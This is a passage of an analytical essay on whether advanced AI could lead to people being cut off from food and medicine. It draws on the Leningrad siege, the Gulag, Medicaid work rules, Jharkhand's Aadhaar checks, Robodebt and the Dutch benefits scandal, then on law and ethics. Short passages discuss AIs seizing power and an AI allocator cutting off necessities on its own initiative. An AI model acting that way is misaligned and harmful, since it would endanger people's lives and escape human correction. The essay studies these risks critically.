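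Ordinary bread has about 250 calories per 100 grams, so a worker's bread ration would have provided about 600 calories a day and a dependant's about 300. The real figures were lower because bakers padded the flour with cellulose, and shops often had none of the other rationed foods. According to EBSCO, more than 11,000 people died in November, and by January between 3,500 and 4,000 were dying each day. Historians commonly put civilian deaths over the whole siege at around 800,000.

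The authorities favoured workers because the city needed shells, repaired tanks and electricity to hold out. Manual workers also burn more energy, and a larger ration gave people a reason to turn up for work. The Soviet Union also graded food by work outside the besieged city. In January 1942 Thompson, a diplomat at the American embassy, reported new daily bread rations of 800 grams for defence workers, 600 for other manual workers and 500 for office staff.

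Equal rations would not have prevented starvation in Leningrad. If about a third of its people held workers' cards, an equal split of the bread would have given everyone 167 grams a day, or a little over 400 calories. The shortage killed people, and the work test affected who died first. People called the dependant's card the *smertnik*, from the Russian word for death.

Families also undid part of the work test by sharing food at home. A mother with a worker's card and two children had 500 grams of bread between them, so if they shared equally, each got 167 grams. She kept her children alive a little longer by giving up a third of the bread meant to keep her working. An allocator that wanted to feed only the technician would have the same difficulty, unless it made her eat at work.

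Party officials ate far better than factory workers. One official, Nikolai Ribkovsky, wrote in his diary that the staff at a party rest home served ham, goose and turkey during his stay in March 1942. This fits selectorate theory better than the idea that food went to people who did useful work, since officials could not make shells but the regime relied on them for control.

The authorities did not want the dependants to die, either. Once Lake Ladoga had frozen hard enough for lorries, they evacuated more than half a million people over the ice between January and April 1942. Britain, which was never so short of food, gave nearly everyone the same basic wartime rations. It allowed miners and farm workers extra cheese, but also reserved milk for young children and pregnant women, who did no war work.

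### Food for output in the Gulag

In the Gulag, the Soviet system of forced-labour camps, the authorities used food to make prisoners work. Anne Applebaum describes in *Gulag* (2003) how Naftaly Frenkel, a prisoner who became a camp official, sorted prisoners in the 1920s by how much work they could do. A ration chart from around 1930 lists 800 grams of bread a day for prisoners fit for heavy work, 500 for those fit for light work and 400 for invalids. Camps later tied rations to how much of a daily quota each prisoner completed.

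A prisoner who missed his quota got less food, which weakened him and made him more likely to miss it again. But the writer Varlam Shalamov, who spent many years in the camps, thought that the large ration killed prisoners rather than the small one, because earning the extra bread took more energy than it provided. In 1942, the worst year, about a quarter of the prisoners in the camps died.

The historian Golfo Alexopoulos found that camps also released many prisoners who were too ill to work, often shortly before they died. This saved food and kept the deaths out of the camps' statistics. She estimates that the Gulag killed at least six million people, while the surviving records show fewer than two million deaths. Other historians dispute her total, but they agree that camps released dying prisoners.

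The camps needed labour, but officials had only a weak reason to keep any particular prisoner alive, because the police could send another. The technician in the scenario would be in the same position as those prisoners if thousands of people could learn to replace a pump.

Both Soviet cases involved real shortages. A ruler in a rich economy run by AI would need some other reason for a work test. It might be control, as in the camps, or the belief that people should earn what they get, which can win votes in a rich democracy.

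### Health insurance for work in Arkansas

In June 2018 Arkansas became the first American state to make people work for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. *How Will Medicaid Work Requirements Affect American Healthcare?* explains that adults aged 30 to 49 had to spend 80 hours a month on work, training or community service, unless they were exempt, for instance because of pregnancy or disability. They also had to report every month, and anyone who failed to comply or report in three months of the same year lost their insurance.

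A federal judge stopped the scheme in April 2019. By then, 18,000 people had lost coverage, around a quarter of those who had to comply.

In *Medicaid Work Requirements*, Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019) used telephone surveys to measure the rule's effects. According to the Commonwealth Fund, they compared Arkansans aged 30 to 49 with younger and older Arkansans, whom the rule did not cover, and with adults in three other states. A change in the economy or in national health policy would probably have affected these groups too, so a drop only among Arkansans aged 30 to 49 would suggest that the rule caused it.

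MMIT's *Did Arkansas' Medicaid Work Requirements Boost Employment?* reports that the share of that group with Medicaid or subsidised private insurance fell from 70.5 percent in 2016 to 63.7 percent in 2018. *The role of nonfinancial factors* puts the drop at more than 10 percentage points relative to the comparison groups. Employment did not change significantly. AJMC quotes the researchers as finding that more than 95 percent of the people the rule targeted already met it or should have been exempt.

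Out of every 1,000 people in the target group, fewer than 50 neither met the work rule nor qualified for an exemption. If about 250 of the 1,000 lost their insurance, at least 200 of them, or four in five, should have kept it. Many had not heard of the rule, did not understand how to report through the state's website or had no internet access.

Sommers, Chen and colleagues surveyed 2,706 people in late 2019 for a follow-up study, *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*, and still found no increase in employment. Coverage had partly recovered, to 66.1 percent. Among people in the age group who had lost Medicaid in the previous year, 56 percent had put off care because of its cost and 64 percent had put off taking medicines. More than 70 percent of the Arkansans surveyed were unsure whether the rule was in force, months after the judge had stopped it.

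### The American law of 2025

Congress has since extended the test to most of the country. Under the budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, certain adults aged 19 to 64 must show that they spend 80 hours a month on work, community service or a work programme, study at least half-time, or earn a minimum income to qualify for Medicaid. According to KFF's *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law*, 44 states, including Washington, D.C., must apply the test from 1 January 2027. Nearly 20 million adults have the kind of Medicaid coverage it mainly affects, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026). The law also raised the upper age limit for a similar work test for food assistance to 64.

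Nebraska started its Medicaid work rules early, in May 2026. Eli McCreary, 64, had kidney cancer, diabetes and a lung disease that left him hardly able to breathe or walk. *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (Pradhan, 2026) reports that a hospital told him he was no longer insured, and that a call-centre worker said he had not met his work requirement. He cancelled a scan and missed his chance to see a specialist for another month. His coverage later resumed. A state employee who decides such cases told Human Rights Watch that the software was not ready and that staff "just sometimes don't know what we're doing".

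Nebraska's health department calls the launch "very successful" and points out that 93 percent of existing enrollees kept their coverage. CBS News' *It's the paperwork, not the work, causing enrollees to lose Medicaid* reports that the other 7 percent were 533 adults who came up for renewal, and that 92 percent of them, roughly 490 people, lost their insurance over paperwork. The state had therefore not established that those 490 weren't working.

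The Urban Institute, a research organisation, projected that between 3 and 7 million people could lose Medicaid in 2028 because of the work requirement, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Strikes Down Trump Rule*. The institute also estimated that between 19 and 37 percent of people who already work could lose coverage, some of them because they would struggle to document their hours.

By late November 2026 the law was still in place, though opponents and officials had softened it. In October a federal judge rejected a rule that would have made seriously ill people prove that their illness stopped them from meeting the work requirement. According to Associated Press' *Judge blocks Trump administration's Medicaid rule forcing sick recipients to prove frailty*, he left in place the work requirement and a rule that states must reject a diagnosis more than a year old. In November CMS, the federal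 agency that runs Medicaid, allowed states to delay removing people until the end of June 2027. States had until 11 December to decide whether to do so. Democrats, who had just won both houses of Congress, promised to repeal the Medicaid changes in January, but Trump could veto the repeal.

This law is far milder than the test in the scenario. It doesn't apply to the nine-year-old, and an American teacher over 65 would get his insulin through Medicare, the insurance for older people. Unpaid community service counts, so people could pass even if no employer wanted them. States can also request an exception for counties where unemployment reaches 8 percent, or one and a half times the national rate if that is lower.

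However, if AI took most of a county's jobs and people stopped looking for work, the official unemployment rate would no longer count them. The rate could then stay below the threshold even though few residents had any work to report. Legislators could abandon these residents without deciding to, by leaving in place a rule they wrote when jobs were plentiful.

### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

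India's public distribution system sells heavily subsidised grain through local ration shops. Some dealers used to sell the grain elsewhere and record sales to people who never came. In 2016 the state of Jharkhand began requiring customers to prove their identity with a fingerprint, which a machine in the shop checked against Aadhaar, India's national identity database. Labourers with worn fingertips and people in villages with poor internet connections could now have trouble getting rice.

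Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the fingerprint requirement with a randomised trial in areas with about 15 million beneficiaries. A lottery determined which areas got the machines first. The requirement alone did not reduce theft. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand received on average 10 percent less.

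In 2017 the state also began to use the machines' records to decide how much grain to send. If a shop needed 1,000 kilograms a month and its records showed that it had handed out 800, the state assumed the other 200 were still on the shelf and sent only 800 the next month. If the dealer had already sold the 200, his customers did not get their full ration. Theft fell a great deal, but so did the amount people received. During the reforms, between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point.

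The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors objected on the website Ideas for India that summaries of the study made it seem as if an experiment had shown that fingerprinting reduced theft. They were right that the lottery covered only the fingerprint requirement, which did not reduce theft. Theft fell after the state changed its deliveries, and the researchers had to estimate the effect of that change without a lottery. Both sides accept that many people entitled to food lost some of it.

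Jharkhand was also cancelling the cards of "ghost beneficiaries", people it said did not exist. The news site The Wire reported that a survey by the same economists found close to 88 percent of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households. In September 2017 an eleven-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in Simdega district after her family lost its card. Her mother said the girl had starved, while officials blamed malaria.

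The state suspended the reduced deliveries after a few months of complaints, but fingerprint checks continued. In 2018 India's Supreme Court let the government keep requiring Aadhaar for welfare. The Wire's *In Jharkhand’s Kunti, Mandatory Aadhaar for Pension Has Excluded the Most Vulnerable* criticises the judges for finding no substantial evidence that Aadhaar excluded people.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran on a large scale from 2016 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. The software divided a person's yearly income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and treated the result as what they had earned in each one. If that was more than the person had reported while on benefits, the government demanded repayment.

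Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. The software spread her A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and treated her as having hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefits. She had to find old payslips to prove otherwise. Officials had previously examined about 20,000 such cases a year, and the software let the department start that many in a week.

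Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this averaging did not comply with the law. From 2017 a tribunal repeatedly decided that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these decisions or change the scheme. The tribunal did not publish its decisions, so other people with the same problem could not find them. Journalists and campaigners collected hundreds of cases. The government conceded only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato, a local government employee, took it to the Federal Court with help from legal aid lawyers.

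A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government repaid what it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts and paid compensation. In 2022, a newly elected government set up a royal commission, a type of public inquiry. The commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving demands for payment.

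### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can get a public subsidy for childcare but must pay part of the cost themselves. For years the tax authority demanded the whole subsidy back if a parent had made a small mistake. A family that had received €10,000 and failed to pay €100 of its own share could owe the full €10,000. Officials also treated many parents as fraudsters and refused to let them repay in instalments. Some parents lost their homes. Child protection services took more than a thousand children of affected parents into care, although it is unclear how often the debts were the reason.

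From 2013 the authority used software to score applications by how likely they were to be wrong, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score. The software helped determine whom the authority investigated, but people had made the rule that ruined those applicants.

The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Parents got more help from the lawyer Eva González Pérez, two members of parliament, and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, who obtained internal documents. A parliamentary inquiry reported an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. Its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the next election in March 2021. The state has since recognised around 40,000 parents as victims.

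Software decides more here than in Medicaid, but none of these systems was intelligent. Robodebt's central calculation was a single division. All of these systems made people on benefits responsible for correcting the government's mistakes. A better program might have made fewer mistakes, but people on benefits would still have borne the consequences of the rest.

Automation can also spare people the burden of proving that they work. CMS urges states to check existing data for evidence of work before asking anyone for documents. Nebraska might have kept most of its 490 people insured that way. Whether people keep a benefit depends largely on what the software does when a record is missing. It can be set to continue the benefit as easily as to stop it.

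### Whether superintelligence is a distraction

Some critics think such cases deserve the attention that now goes to scenarios about future AI. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes this argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that talk of a machine that could end humanity serves the companies building AI, because it presents them as the only ones able to control the danger. Meanwhile, algorithms already determine how warehouse workers move, and the laws that should protect those workers are increasingly inadequate.

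O'Sullivan's evidence is mainly about what governments have done. An American executive order of 2023 mentioned civil rights and labour, but its strongest obligations applied to very large models. (Trump revoked it in January 2025, which did not help people on benefits either.) Britain set up a body to study extreme risks. O'Sullivan concedes that abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions of control that later informed more practical policy.

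Kevin De Liban spent 12 years as a legal aid lawyer in Arkansas. His *Austerity Intelligence* (2025) describes clients who lost Medicaid or unemployment benefits because a system failed to recognise valid paperwork or wrongly recorded them as owning someone else's bank account. Software also cut the home care of people with quadriplegia, whose condition could not have improved. He thinks such losses weaken democracy, because people who spend their days on the phone to a benefits office have little time to vote or organise.

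These critics are right that software already keeps people from food and medicine, and that this harm is certain, unlike the scenario. But there is some evidence that, among the public, worry about future catastrophe doesn't crowd out worry about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news about existential risks from AI to some of the 10,800 participants in three survey experiments in the United States and Britain. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which continued to concern them more. O'Sullivan, however, is talking about legislators and funders, who have to divide limited time and money, and the experiments did not cover them.

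Another reply is that the present cases and the scenario share a mechanism. Someone sets a condition for getting a necessity, a system applies it to millions of people, and those it wrongly excludes can't easily reach anyone with the power to correct it. De Liban writes that people with low incomes are the first targets but "won't be the last". On this view, a right to a human decision, or a rule that benefits continue during an appeal, would help McCreary now and might help the teacher later.

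The reply works best where the people who control the AI decide who gets food, medicine and benefits. But it does not answer Drago and Laine's worry that AGI would leave a government with no reason to respect a right to appeal. People who study benefits systems and people who study AGI therefore both want good appeals, but only those who study AGI have to explain who would enforce them against a ruler who doesn't need workers or voters.

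### Courts, journalists and elections in the scenario

The judge who stopped the Arkansas scheme found that federal officials had not properly considered how many people would lose coverage, even though Medicaid's purpose was to provide it. Courts used similar reasoning to block most of the 13 state schemes that the first Trump administration had approved, according to Ballotpedia's *Medicaid work requirements*. But in 2025 Congress wrote the work test into the law itself, so that argument no longer defeats it. Judges can still stop officials from making the test stricter than Congress intended, as the judge in October did.

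Journalists depended on people inside the system. Officials leaked documents in the Netherlands, staff who worked on Robodebt objected to it, and a Nebraska caseworker talked to human rights researchers. If AI did their work, far fewer people would be able to notice and report a mistake. An AI might report it, but only if whoever ran the system allowed that.

Rutte's re-election suggests that a leader can stay in power after a scandal affecting tens of thousands of families in a country of 17 million. After AGI, the excluded could be numerous enough to outvote everyone else, which would help the teacher if election winners could still give orders to whoever controlled the AI.

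How long a cutoff lasts also matters. The Arkansas rule lasted ten months, Robodebt more than three years and the Dutch practice over a decade. Governments could repay the money afterwards, and most of the people affected managed to eat in the meantime. But someone who depends entirely on insulin can die within days or weeks of losing it. In Leningrad and the camps, hunger killed people who had no independent court or free press to turn to.

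To protect people in advance, a government could require its software to keep supplying food and medicine until a human official has reviewed the case and any appeal has failed. This rule would have helped most of the people who lost Medicaid over paperwork, and it would help the teacher as long as the people who can change the software have to obey the law.

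## Whether withholding necessities would amount to elimination

If someone cut off the retired teacher's insulin and nobody restored it, he would probably die within weeks, and it would be fair to say that whoever cut it off had eliminated him. But people also use "economic elimination" for milder outcomes. It can mean losing one's economic role, as the teacher did when he retired, or one's income, as he would if his pension stopped. In the harshest sense, it means that people die because others withhold food, medicine or another necessity.

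### From losing a job to losing a life

Having an economic role doesn't always determine whether a person eats. A nine-year-old has no economic role or income and still eats, while many prisoners in the Gulag starved even though they had a role.

Even so, writers often argue that people will lose their economic roles and then conclude, with little argument, that those people will die. Duvenaud told Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", and that AI will end this protection. Even if he is right about people who are needed, it doesn't follow that life will become terrible for everyone else, because property, law or affection might protect them. The Gulag also suggests that being needed protects people less than he thinks. Duvenaud admits that this is one of the "fuzzier parts" of his story.

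People who lost their work would die from it only if they also had no other claim on necessities and could not provide them for one another.

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes several things that AIs might do to people after seizing power. They might control what people do (domination), take away people's ability to get food and shelter and to build a good life (incapacitation), or leave humanity with no influence over how civilisation develops (disenfranchisement). He treats extinction as a separate matter, though disenfranchisement would make it more likely, because people who want humanity to survive now make many decisions.

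The scenario of the technician and the teacher is a case of incapacitation, so evidence that people would lose political influence isn't enough to establish it. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and he considers the case for expecting such AI speculative.

### How people starve when there is food

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people who lose their income can starve even where there is enough food, if they have no legal way to get it. Everyone starts with some things of their own, such as land, tools and the ability to work. Sen used "entitlements" to mean everything a person could get with these by growing food, selling their work, trading or claiming benefits. A person whose entitlements don't include enough food will starve unless someone gives them some or they steal it.

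For someone who lives by selling one thing, the calculation is simple:

food they can buy = amount sold × its price ÷ price of food

Suppose a fisherman sells 3 kilos of fish a day at 2 rupees a kilo, and rice also costs 2 rupees a kilo. He can buy 3 kilos of rice, and his family needs 2. If the price of rice rises to 6 rupees, he can buy only 1 kilo. If his customers then have less to spend on fish and its price falls to 1 rupee, he can buy only half a kilo. He still catches as many fish, and the district may have as much rice as before.

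Sen's main example was the 1943 famine in Bengal, then part of British India. It killed between two and three million people by most estimates. Japan had occupied Burma the year before and cut off Burma's rice exports. British officials had removed rice and boats from coastal areas to keep them from an invading army, and a cyclone had damaged crops. Military spending was also pushing up prices. In Calcutta, the wholesale price of a maund of rice (about 37 kilograms) rose from 13 or 14 rupees in December 1942 to 37 rupees the following August.

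Farm labourers and fishermen, whose earnings had not kept up, were among the worst affected. Peasants who grew their own rice, and sharecroppers who kept part of the harvest, did much better. Sen calculated that the supply of rice and wheat in 1943 was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 percent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

Bengal also had something close to a service test. From 1942 the government and large employers supplied cheap food to soldiers, civil servants and workers in war industries, and to many of their families. Buying rice for them raised the price of rice for everyone else. The officials wanted to keep the factories running and did not want to starve fishermen.

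Other researchers dispute Sen's figures. Peter Bowbrick argued in 1986 that the crop statistics were unreliable and that Sen had badly underestimated the shortage. In 2003 the historian Mark Tauger cited records from two rice research stations where a fungal disease had destroyed much of the 1942 crop. If the disease did similar damage throughout Bengal, food was far scarcer than Sen thought, but records from two stations are not enough to establish the size of the province's harvest. The historian Cormac Ó Gráda concluded that there was a real shortage and that the authorities could have relieved it with imports if they had not put the war first.

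Sen replied that his account does not require food to have been plentiful, because even a severe shortage would not by itself explain why fishermen died while factory workers in Calcutta mostly survived. This is a good defence of his theory, but the dispute still matters for AI because, if the critics are right, Bengal is weak evidence that people would starve in a rich economy with plenty of food. Sen's account of the 1974 famine in Bangladesh is better evidence, because more food was available per person that year than in the years around it.

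AGI could reduce people's entitlements by lowering what their work is worth, by making food more expensive, or both. But benefits are entitlements too, and Sen thought that they, rather than high average incomes, kept mass unemployment from causing famine in rich countries. On his account, survival would depend less on how much food the machines produced than on whether the teacher's pension still bought enough.

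### What international law forbids

Sen wrote that "starvation deaths can reflect legality with a vengeance". In Bengal, people died in front of well-stocked shops that police were protecting, and the shopkeepers broke no law by refusing to give their food away.

International law gives people some claim to necessities. Governments that have joined the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) recognise everyone's right to adequate food, social security, education and the highest attainable standard of health. The Covenant also requires primary school to be compulsory and free. It does not mention electricity, but the UN committee that monitors it counts energy for cooking, heating and lighting as part of adequate housing.

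None of these rights depends on a person's usefulness, so a government that fed only data-centre workers would break its promise to everyone else. Governments may fulfil these rights gradually, but they have to use the maximum of their available resources. If AI made a country ten times richer, its government would therefore have much less excuse for letting people go hungry. However, the Covenant relies mainly on governments to report on their own progress, and the United States has never ratified it.

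Criminal law can apply to the individuals responsible. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes extermination a crime against humanity. This includes intentionally depriving people of food and medicine in a way "calculated to bring about the destruction of part of a population". *The International Criminal Court Act 2001 (Elements of Crimes) Regulations 2001* reproduce the court's requirements in British law. Prosecutors must prove that the accused killed at least one person as part of a mass killing of civilians. The killing must also be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and the accused must have known or intended that it was. The attack need not involve soldiers, but a state or an organisation must have had a policy of carrying it out.

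The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) covers only acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". Retired, disabled and unemployed people are not such groups, so a government that starved everyone it considered useless could kill millions without committing genocide in law. The deaths could be genocide if the government used a test of usefulness as a pretext for starving an ethnic minority.

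### Applying the law to an AI, its controllers and a market

The International Criminal Court could not try an AI that cut people off on its own initiative, because the court tries only human beings. Giving AIs the legal status that companies have would not change this. The people who built the AI might be guilty if they knew it would starve people, but carelessness alone would generally not be enough. Commanders and other superiors can be responsible for crimes they failed to prevent, but only if they had effective control over whoever committed them, and nobody has such control over an AI that no human can overrule.

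Human controllers would be in much greater legal danger. A minister who told an AI to stop insulin deliveries could not blame the software. He might say that he had wanted to save money and had not wanted anyone to die, but under the Rome Statute people also intend a result if they know it will follow in the ordinary course of events. It is less clear whether such knowledge is enough to show that he had "calculated" the destruction of part of a population. He could also commit the crime by failing to act. According to the Case Matrix Network, the judges who tried the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić in a different court held that extermination can involve "any act, omission or combination thereof".

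A case about Gaza shows that extermination may be hard to establish. In November 2024 judges at the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. They found reasonable grounds to believe that a lack of food, water, electricity, fuel and medical supplies had created conditions calculated to destroy part of Gaza's civilian population (International Criminal Court, 2024). From evidence that went up to May 2024, they could not determine that every element of extermination was present, but they did find reasonable grounds for the crime against humanity of murder. A warrant is not a conviction, and Israel rejects the allegations. Still, the decision suggests that controllers who withheld necessities could face a murder charge even if prosecutors could not establish extermination.

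A market that priced people out of necessities would probably involve no international crime. The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes* (2000) requires a state or organisation to actively promote or encourage an attack on civilians. In exceptional circumstances, deliberately failing to act can meet this requirement if the failure is consciously aimed at encouraging an attack, but judges cannot infer such a policy from inaction alone. A government would therefore not be guilty of extermination merely because it did nothing while data centres bid up the price of electricity.

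The government could still be in breach of the Covenant. CGLJ's *Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* explains that governments must take reasonable steps to stop others from interfering with people's rights, and must create the conditions people need to enjoy them. The teacher might have a good claim against his government even though nobody had committed a crime against him.

Both kinds of law depend on someone to enforce them. The United States and China, which lead the development of AI, have not joined the International Criminal Court. The court could usually prosecute their leaders only for crimes in a member country, or if the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto, asked it to.

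### Killing and letting die

Conduct can be legal and still be as bad as killing. In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels imagined two men who would each inherit a fortune if a young cousin died. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes to the bathroom planning to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and Jones watches him drown. Rachels thought Jones acted as badly as Smith. If he was right, a ruler who gains from people's starvation cannot excuse himself by saying he only let them starve.

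The philosopher Philippa Foot thought the duty not to harm people is generally stronger than the duty to help them. She admitted that there is something wrong with us for letting people in poor countries starve, but she thought it would be much worse to send them poisoned food.

Even on Foot's view, it can be hard to tell whether someone who withdraws help is killing or letting die. Jeff McMahan argued in 1993 that the answer depends partly on who was providing the help. Suppose a billionaire pays for a clinic that gives the teacher free insulin, and then stops paying. If the teacher dies, the billionaire has probably let him die. If a rival instead sends guards to turn the delivery van away and the teacher dies, the rival has killed him.

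The scenario requires the allocator to stop other people from supplying food and medicine, so it looks more like blocking aid than ceasing to give it. If an allocator had taken people's farms, fed them for ten years and then stopped, it could not say that it was merely ending its generosity, because it had removed their other means of staying alive.

This distinction is little help when a market prices people out, because it may be that no one person killed them or chose to let them die. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung proposed the term "structural violence" for such cases in 1969. He counted it as violence whenever people's lives are avoidably worse than they could be. He did not count a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century, which was probably unavoidable, but a death from it today would count because doctors have the means to prevent it. By this standard, hunger would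 become a clearer case of violence as AI made food cheaper to provide.

The economist Kenneth Boulding objected that Galtung was using a metaphor. He argued that poverty and assault have different causes and remedies, so using one word for both makes each harder to understand. He seems right about the remedies. A court can imprison the guard who turned the van away, but prices fall only if someone builds power stations or changes the rules of the market. Galtung's term is still a useful reminder that a death nobody intended can be avoidable, and that people can have a duty to prevent it.

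### Exclusion and exploitation

The economist Joan Robinson wrote in 1962 that the misery of being exploited by capitalists is nothing compared with the misery of not being exploited at all. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) makes a similar point about AGI and poorer countries. Colonial rulers brutally exploited the people they conquered but depended on their labour. In the worst future the paper describes, an economy run by AI would bypass people in poorer countries altogether and have a use for at most their land and minerals.

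Lechuga López and Lara think exclusion could begin long before machines can do everyone's work. Suppose a seamstress sells clothes for cash and keeps no records. An AI that decides who gets loans turns her down because it cannot check her income. Without the loan she cannot fill a large order from a company, so she still has no record to show the next lender. People may still want her clothes, but she gradually loses her customers. Lechuga López and Lara consider a worsening of today's inequality more likely than people becoming completely irrelevant, and also describe a future in which AI gives everyone access to expert medicine and teaching.

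The sociologist Erik Olin Wright argued that exclusion might be more dangerous than exploitation, because an employer who exploits workers needs them to stay alive and cooperate, so the workers can bargain by withholding their labour. European settlers in North America mostly wanted the inhabitants' land rather than their labour, and Wright thought this made it easier for the settlers to kill them or drive them out.

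Being exploited doesn't reliably keep people alive. Caribbean sugar planters worked many enslaved people to death while they could buy others cheaply, and the Gulag could likewise replace its prisoners. People without work may still have other leverage, such as their votes.

### Whether anyone has a duty to provide

Some people think nobody owes the teacher food unless they have promised it to him or harmed him. On this view, a woman who invests in robots and grows wheat with them has taken nothing from him. It would be kind of her to share the wheat, but nobody may force her to. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended a view of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and compared taxes on earnings to forced labour.

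The teacher can reply that he has a prior claim, because he paid into his pension for forty years and stopping it would break an agreement. The child in his town has paid for nothing, so cannot make the same argument.

But Nozick set a limit on property that could also protect the child. He thought that nobody may take something out of common use if this leaves others worse off than if it had stayed in common use. His example was the only water hole in a desert, whose owner may not charge whatever he likes. If the owners of AI acquired nearly all the farmland and power, people who could once have fed themselves might have a claim against them even on Nozick's terms. His objection to taxation would also be weaker, because a tax on robot-grown wheat would take very little of anyone's labour.

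Others think the duty to help needs no promise or earlier harm. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that you ought to save a drowning child even if it ruins your clothes, and that you ought to help starving strangers for the same reason. In a very rich economy, saving the teacher might cost the owners far less than the price of a suit. Someone who rejects compulsory taxes could accept Singer's argument and still insist that giving must be voluntary. The teacher would then depend on the owners' willingness to give.

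### The claims of digital minds

An allocator might also argue that the energy and land that keep people alive could do more good elsewhere. If AIs can have experiences, some might be happier than people while using fewer resources. The critics who would call Duvenaud's landowning family selfish might add that the family's acre could support millions of morally better digital beings.

The number of digital minds an acre could support depends on how efficient they are. Solar panels covering an acre might supply about 160 kilowatts on average, enough for about 8,000 minds if each used 20 watts, roughly as much as a human brain. To support millions, each would have to use less than a hundredth of that power. Engineers may achieve this one day, but nobody yet knows whether any AI has experiences.

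Duvenaud replies to his imagined critics that it would be very surprising if the best possible future required everyone alive today to die. He fears that competition would instead produce "locust-like beings" that value growth for its own sake. He therefore wants people to stay in control, so that they can create other minds later if they decide that would be good. Wiblin objected that if some things are valuable whatever people think, machines might bring them about without human approval. Duvenaud doesn't believe in that kind of value, and thinks that people determine what matters. But his view gives the teacher little protection from controllers who decide that he doesn't matter.

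Two better replies don't depend on Duvenaud's view of morality. First, adding up happiness ignores that the teacher is a separate person, who gets nothing in return when someone else's happiness outweighs his death. The same reasoning would allow a government to kill a sad family and give its house to a cheerful one. Second, it matters whether the digital minds already exist. If nobody creates a happy mind, no one has lost anything, whereas the teacher would lose his life. Digital minds that already existed would have a stronger claim, but an operator could perhaps pause them during a power shortage and restart them unharmed, which is impossible with the teacher.

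Society may not have to choose between providing for people and providing for digital minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider giving 99.99 percent of resources to digital minds and 0.01 percent to humans. The digital minds would lose almost nothing, and in a rich enough civilisation people could live very well. At today's prices, 0.01 percent would pay everyone $27 a day, the American poverty line, once world output was about 4,600 times what it is now. Until then, people would need a larger share to receive that much.

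Even someone who rejected the compromise could not use this argument to defend feeding only useful people. It supports giving energy to whoever benefits most from each unit, and the technician's skill with pumps doesn't make her any happier than the teacher.
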